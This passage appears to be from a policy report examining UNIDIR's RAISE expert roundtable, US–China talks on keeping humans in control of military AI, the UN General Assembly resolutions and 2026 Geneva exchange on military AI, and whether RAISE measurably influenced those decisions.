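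Jingjie He made the most direct case for RAISE itself. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, He described UN-sponsored platforms, in contrast to mechanisms dominated by states, as "neutral, depoliticized, and inclusive spaces" where people could share knowledge and build confidence despite the tensions between their governments. He then described a project in which Amnesty International, the company Element AI and almost 29,000 volunteers developed tools to search satellite images for signs of conflict in Darfur. Such systems remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image or other input to make the software misread it.

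Karimian spoke next and agreed with He on the need to involve many kinds of organisation. Digital Watch's transcript shows a Chinese researcher and an employee of an American company discussing AI and security in public, without hostility. Neither mentioned export controls in their opening remarks. This restraint helps people to keep talking, but if Shen is right that the controls are a main source of distrust, a forum that avoids politics will have difficulty reducing that distrust.

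### Official talks between the United States and China

Much of what the American and Chinese governments have agreed on military AI is known only from short statements. Strategic Foresight Group says Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control AI in nuclear weapons. The experts who met in Geneva two weeks later discussed how to carry out that agreement.

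Contact increased in September 2026, when American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. The two governments agreed to hold another round in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's one-page announcement of these plans gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

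US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. He expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. On his return, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.

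The scope of this promise is unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a single drone's choice of target. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent, in the same interview, as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions" and the launch of a major operation without a human. An army could satisfy that narrower rule if a general approved an offensive and software then selected the targets. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

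Bessent's announcement is also an American account of what both presidents accepted. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, which fits Bessent's version but is much less specific about armed forces. Trump used the same talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation.

The dispute over technology continued alongside the diplomacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to remain the main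 channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue as one of several other routes. That position leaves room for a UN institute such as UNIDIR, but it does not commit China to anything RAISE proposes.

### What an expert roundtable can add

Bessent's announcement is vague, which is a good argument for expert talks. If a human must be involved, somebody has to decide what that person needs to know, how long they need to think and which operations count as major. Finance and trade officials are poorly placed to answer those questions. RAISE's members, who include an engineer who works on human systems, a Kenyan defence official and a Red Cross adviser on technology, could at least set out the options.

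Experts can also find misunderstandings before negotiators write them into a text. In one small example, talks between Chinese and American experts revealed confusion over the Chinese term for AI safety and security. A wider group can then ask whether a rule that suits two superpowers would work for an army with fewer trained operators, or for India and Pakistan, where commanders might have only minutes to respond to a warning.

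A sceptic would point out that Washington and Beijing have discussed AI without RAISE, through trade negotiators and meetings between their presidents, and that none of the published accounts credits an expert group. RAISE's members cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Those who work for state institutions may have little freedom to depart from official policy, so they might say the same things in private as in public. People who accept an invitation to discuss cooperation are probably also more willing to compromise than the officials who would have to approve the result.

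The lack of a visible effect on American or Chinese policy is only weak evidence against RAISE, because private advice can work without leaving a public trace. But that possibility gives UNIDIR no grounds to claim an effect. The available evidence supports only the claim that people from rival states belong to the same group and that some of them have stayed in contact. The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue looks better suited to carrying ideas between Washington and Beijing. RAISE's advantage is that it includes people from other countries, so it could test whether an agreement between the two powers makes sense to governments that had no part in writing it.

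## The public conferences and the UN debate on military AI

RAISE's first two meetings were private. UNIDIR then held two public conferences in Geneva on the roundtable's subjects, in March 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, governments began to debate military AI in the UN General Assembly, and each conference took place close to an important date in that debate.

### The General Assembly's first resolution

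In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one about sustainable development and one about capacity-building, and deliberately excluded military uses from both. It addressed those uses on 24 December 2024 in resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea had proposed. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), this was the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, the UN's phrase for every military use of AI from logistics to targeting.

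The Assembly affirmed that international law applies at all stages of a system's life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, focusing on areas other than LAWS. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups had until 11 April 2025 to send in their views.

### The first conference

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics (AISE25) at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, on 27–28 March 2025, two weeks before that deadline. The conference was open to all, but Afina and Mannsperger give no attendance figure in their report. UNIDIR designed the programme to build on RAISE's work and organised it mainly around the roundtable's six priority areas.

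RAISE members also helped to run the event. Drew of the Red Cross, Karimian of Microsoft and Hassan of the Kenyan defence ministry sat on the five-person jury that reviewed proposals for presentations. Karimian, Kozyulin, Ng and Xiao were among the speakers. This is the clearest case of the roundtable shaping something beyond its own meetings. Microsoft provided funding for the programme that organised the conference, and Advai, a company whose chief executive spoke on the second day's opening panel, supported the conference separately.

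In a message to the conference, the Secretary-General called on governments to turn commitments into action, with human rights, dignity and agency at the centre. The Secretary-General also said the discussion had now come to the UN, where every member state could take part.

Speakers with very different outlooks agreed that AI is developing faster than governments can write rules for it. Several also wanted practical guidance for procurement officers, commanders and legal advisers, because there were already plenty of general principles.

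They agreed less on how to respond to the speed of development. Jibu Elias of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, criticised developers for putting speed and sophistication before responsibility, and wanted them to change their approach from the earliest stages. Arnault Valli of Comand AI, a defence software company, largely accepted the pace and argued that regulation in one country will not stop development elsewhere, so the question is which values and legal standards are non-negotiable. This is a fair objection to relying on national rules, though it also supports negotiating international ones.

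Participants also disagreed about the role of humans. Many states and organisations consider some form of human supervision or control necessary to comply with humanitarian law, but others at the conference argued that a human can sometimes be a liability. In its regional consultations on LAWS, UNIDIR had found a similar division among states over whether existing law was sufficient.

An example from Jeroen van der Vlugt, a Dutch defence official, helps explain why the UN debates lethal autonomous weapons separately from military AI. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships can target incoming missiles largely by itself, but it runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch do not class as AI, so a rule about AI could fail to cover it. Software that only advises a commander on whom to attack could likewise fall outside a rule about autonomous weapons.

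UNIDIR published this account in 2026 as the first of three *AISE Markers* reports intended to link one conference to the next. The deadline for submitting views had passed more than a year earlier, so no government could have used the report in its submission. Any influence UNIDIR had on the submissions must have come from the event itself or from its other work.

### The Secretary-General's report and the second resolution

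UNIDIR also contributed more directly, through a briefing note on military AI, its own submission to the Secretary-General and, in 2025, a road map of policy recommendations. The Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, followed on 5 June 2025, with the views of states and other contributors in an annex. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe it as the first such report by a Secretary-General.

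South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, in which about 80 states and observers took part. The following month, it and the Netherlands introduced a second resolution. The main addition was a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, at an estimated extra cost of about $77,600.

More than 60 states co-sponsored the text. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that some governments were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches. The sponsors therefore proposed gradual steps and did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

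The Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The automatic transcript of the meeting has 163 votes in favour. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi were among the opponents.

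### Why the United States and Russia voted against

The United States had backed the first resolution in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. A year later its delegate told the Committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, and called any attempt to settle AI's future through the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would also hold back innovation. The United States also rejected the references to human rights law but remained willing to discuss military AI with other countries in settings outside the UN.

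The change of administration probably explains the reversal better than the change in the text, because a three-day informal exchange could not bind anyone and the American objection applied to almost any UN role. But the concern about where the talks might lead had some basis. The sponsors had left open what would follow the exchange, and most of the states that later attended it wanted a further UN process.

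Russia had already voted against the 2024 resolution. Its delegate said the second text promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, with criteria not found in humanitarian law. Russia also complained that the sponsors favoured REAIM, exaggerated the dangers of AI and gave too little weight to its potential to reduce errors. It wanted any discussion to take place in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all member states and works by consensus.

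Other governments also had concerns about the word "responsible". Iran abstained on the resolution, partly because it considered the term ambiguous and restrictive. Mexico voted in favour but complained that states had not yet agreed on what responsible use means. AISE25 had covered this problem seven months earlier. Afina and Mannsperger explain that the term "responsible AI" came from civilian industry and universities, and that defence organisations gave less weight to privacy and explainability and more to reliability and safety. The lexicon that UNIDIR promised in 2024 could have made these differences clearer, but it would not have satisfied Russia, which objected to the policy behind the word.

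China voted for the resolution and did not explain its vote to the Committee. The vote is consistent with its stated preference for the UN as the main channel for governing AI. India also voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs referring to human rights law, because it holds that humanitarian law alone governs armed conflict.

These reservations suggest that the large majority favoured further discussion more than any particular rules. A more specific resolution at the same General Assembly meeting had much less support. It demanded human control over nuclear weapons command systems, including those that use AI, and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it.

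When states voted separately on paragraphs of the military AI text, the one that opened the exchange to researchers, civil society and industry received 143 votes in favour and four against, the most against any paragraph in that series. The paragraph also set the length of the meeting, so the opponents may not all have objected to outside participants. Russia did object to their role elsewhere in the resolution. Including companies and researchers, on which RAISE depends, therefore has broad but not universal support among states.

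### The exchange of June 2026

UNODA held the exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that it was the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), most of the states present wanted a new UN process open to all. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Some wanted to give the group specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, so that it would not simply repeat general positions.

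Russia attended and submitted a working paper. It would accept a consensus-based dialogue if all the major powers took part, and it again proposed the Disarmament Commission as the forum. This was not very practical, because earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the Commission could meet only informally. China supported a new UN process and accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

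The General Assembly could probably vote to create a working group without American or Russian support. Choosing the group's rules would be harder. A consensus rule might persuade both countries to take part, because either could block a result it opposed, but so could every other participant.

### The second conference

UNIDIR opened its second conference, the two-day AISE26, the next morning at the Palais des Nations and online. Diplomats who had come for the exchange could stay to question engineers, company staff and researchers, which is a practical benefit, though hard to measure.

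The programme had four themes in place of the six areas used in 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* outlines them:

| Theme | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|
| Technological foundations | Algorithmic bias, AI agents, testing of defence systems |
| Applications and integration | Countering an opponent's AI, dependence on infrastructure, human factors |
| Stakeholder perspectives | Investors, industry practice, regional approaches |
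| Governance | Accountability, links with other disarmament work |

UNIDIR also added demonstrations and interactive roundtables, and held a series of webinars beforehand. The new programme gave more attention to the technology and to investors. The 2024 brief hardly mentions investors, although their decisions can determine which military products a young company develops.

Afina and Mannsperger had set several questions for AISE26, including what form a UN process should take and how companies should participate. UNIDIR's article on the event (2026) calls the conference "a catalyst for action" and describes its format and aims, but does not report any answers to those questions, points of disagreement or agreed conclusions. This leaves much less evidence about the substance of AISE26 than of AISE25.

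An article in Just Security gives some outside support to UNIDIR's account of its role. It suggests that Geneva may be becoming the permanent place for discussing military AI through the exchange, the conference and the Centre, which UNIDIR launched on the last day of the exchange. The article says UNIDIR organised the conference but does not mention RAISE.

### Autumn 2026

UNODA was due to give the First Committee a written summary of the exchange in autumn 2026, and states could in theory have created a working group then. But the Committee met in October, and the parties to the CCW were not due to decide the future of their talks on LAWS until November. A group created in October might have duplicated those talks, though waiting risked losing momentum. Published accounts of the Committee's session do not make clear what, if anything, states decided on the wider subject of military AI.

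In the separate talks on autonomous weapons, states committed in November to developing rules by 2028, although Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

On 20 October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced that it would launch another forum within the Centre two days later, to bring together people from "every relevant sector and all over the world". ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. It calls the forum the first international one for the key players and does not mention RAISE, which UNIDIR had described in similar terms a year earlier.

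Geiss also said that the Centre had received funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States. If so, the US government paid for UN research on military AI while refusing to join UN talks about it. That gives UNIDIR a useful way to stay in contact with a government that rejects the formal process.

### UNIDIR's work with REAIM

UNIDIR is also closely involved in REAIM, and Afina attended all five regional consultations held before the 2026 summit. Some states have doubts about a forum outside the UN. South Korea's ambassador told AISE25 that REAIM is an incubator for ideas that could gradually develop into norms. If so, those doubts matter less, because REAIM could play that role without replacing the UN.

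The organisers of REAIM did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia called the process "destructive" at the UN exchange in June. The United States refused to attend that exchange but has not rejected REAIM in the same way. Kenya plans to host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, so the two sets of talks will probably continue side by side.

UNIDIR can carry ideas between the public conferences and the UN debate because it is involved in both. This may lose it some trust in Moscow, where officials regard REAIM's central idea as a Western one. Kozyulin's place in RAISE shows that UNIDIR still has at least one contact in a Russian state institution.

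### The links between RAISE and the UN decisions

The dates are the most visible connection between UNIDIR's events and the decisions of states.

| UNIDIR event | Step at the UN | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE side event, 24 October 2024 | First Committee session that led to resolution 79/239 | During the session |
| AISE25, 27–28 March 2025 | Deadline for views, 11 April 2025 | Two weeks before |
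| AISE26, 18–19 June 2026 | Informal exchange, 15–17 June 2026 | The day after |

UNIDIR notes that AISE25 took place before the deadline. Participants could therefore have used what they heard there, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. AISE26 could not have affected the exchange because it took place afterwards, though it might have influenced later positions.

The personal and financial links are stronger. The two sponsors of the resolutions were South Korea, which helps fund RAISE, and the Netherlands, which supports the UNIDIR programme behind it and has an official among RAISE's members. Both therefore had easy access to the group's ideas. But influence could also have run the other way, with two governments that already wanted a broad debate on military AI supporting an institute that could prepare for it.

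Shared themes are weak evidence of influence between RAISE and the General Assembly. The Assembly's reference to the whole life cycle of AI matches one of RAISE's six areas, and the decision to invite industry matches RAISE's method. But REAIM had promoted a similar approach since 2023. The Dutch foreign ministry had also set up a separate Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that year, with 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. The commission studied definitions, responsibility and governance, so states could have found much the same ideas in its work.

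Direct acknowledgement of RAISE would be better evidence of its influence, but there is little sign of any. The paragraphs of resolution 80/58 that created the exchange, as UNODA reproduces them, do not mention RAISE, and no delegation mentioned it when introducing the resolution or explaining its vote in the First Committee. UNODA's short summary of A/80/78 does not mention it either, although a summary could easily omit one contributor among many. Diplomats seldom credit a workshop for their positions, so the lack of acknowledgement does not rule out influence.

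UNIDIR states in its 2026 article that the AISE25 conference "established itself as a channel for substantive input" into governance initiatives at several levels. It does not identify a government that changed its position or a passage that negotiators adopted as a result of the conference.
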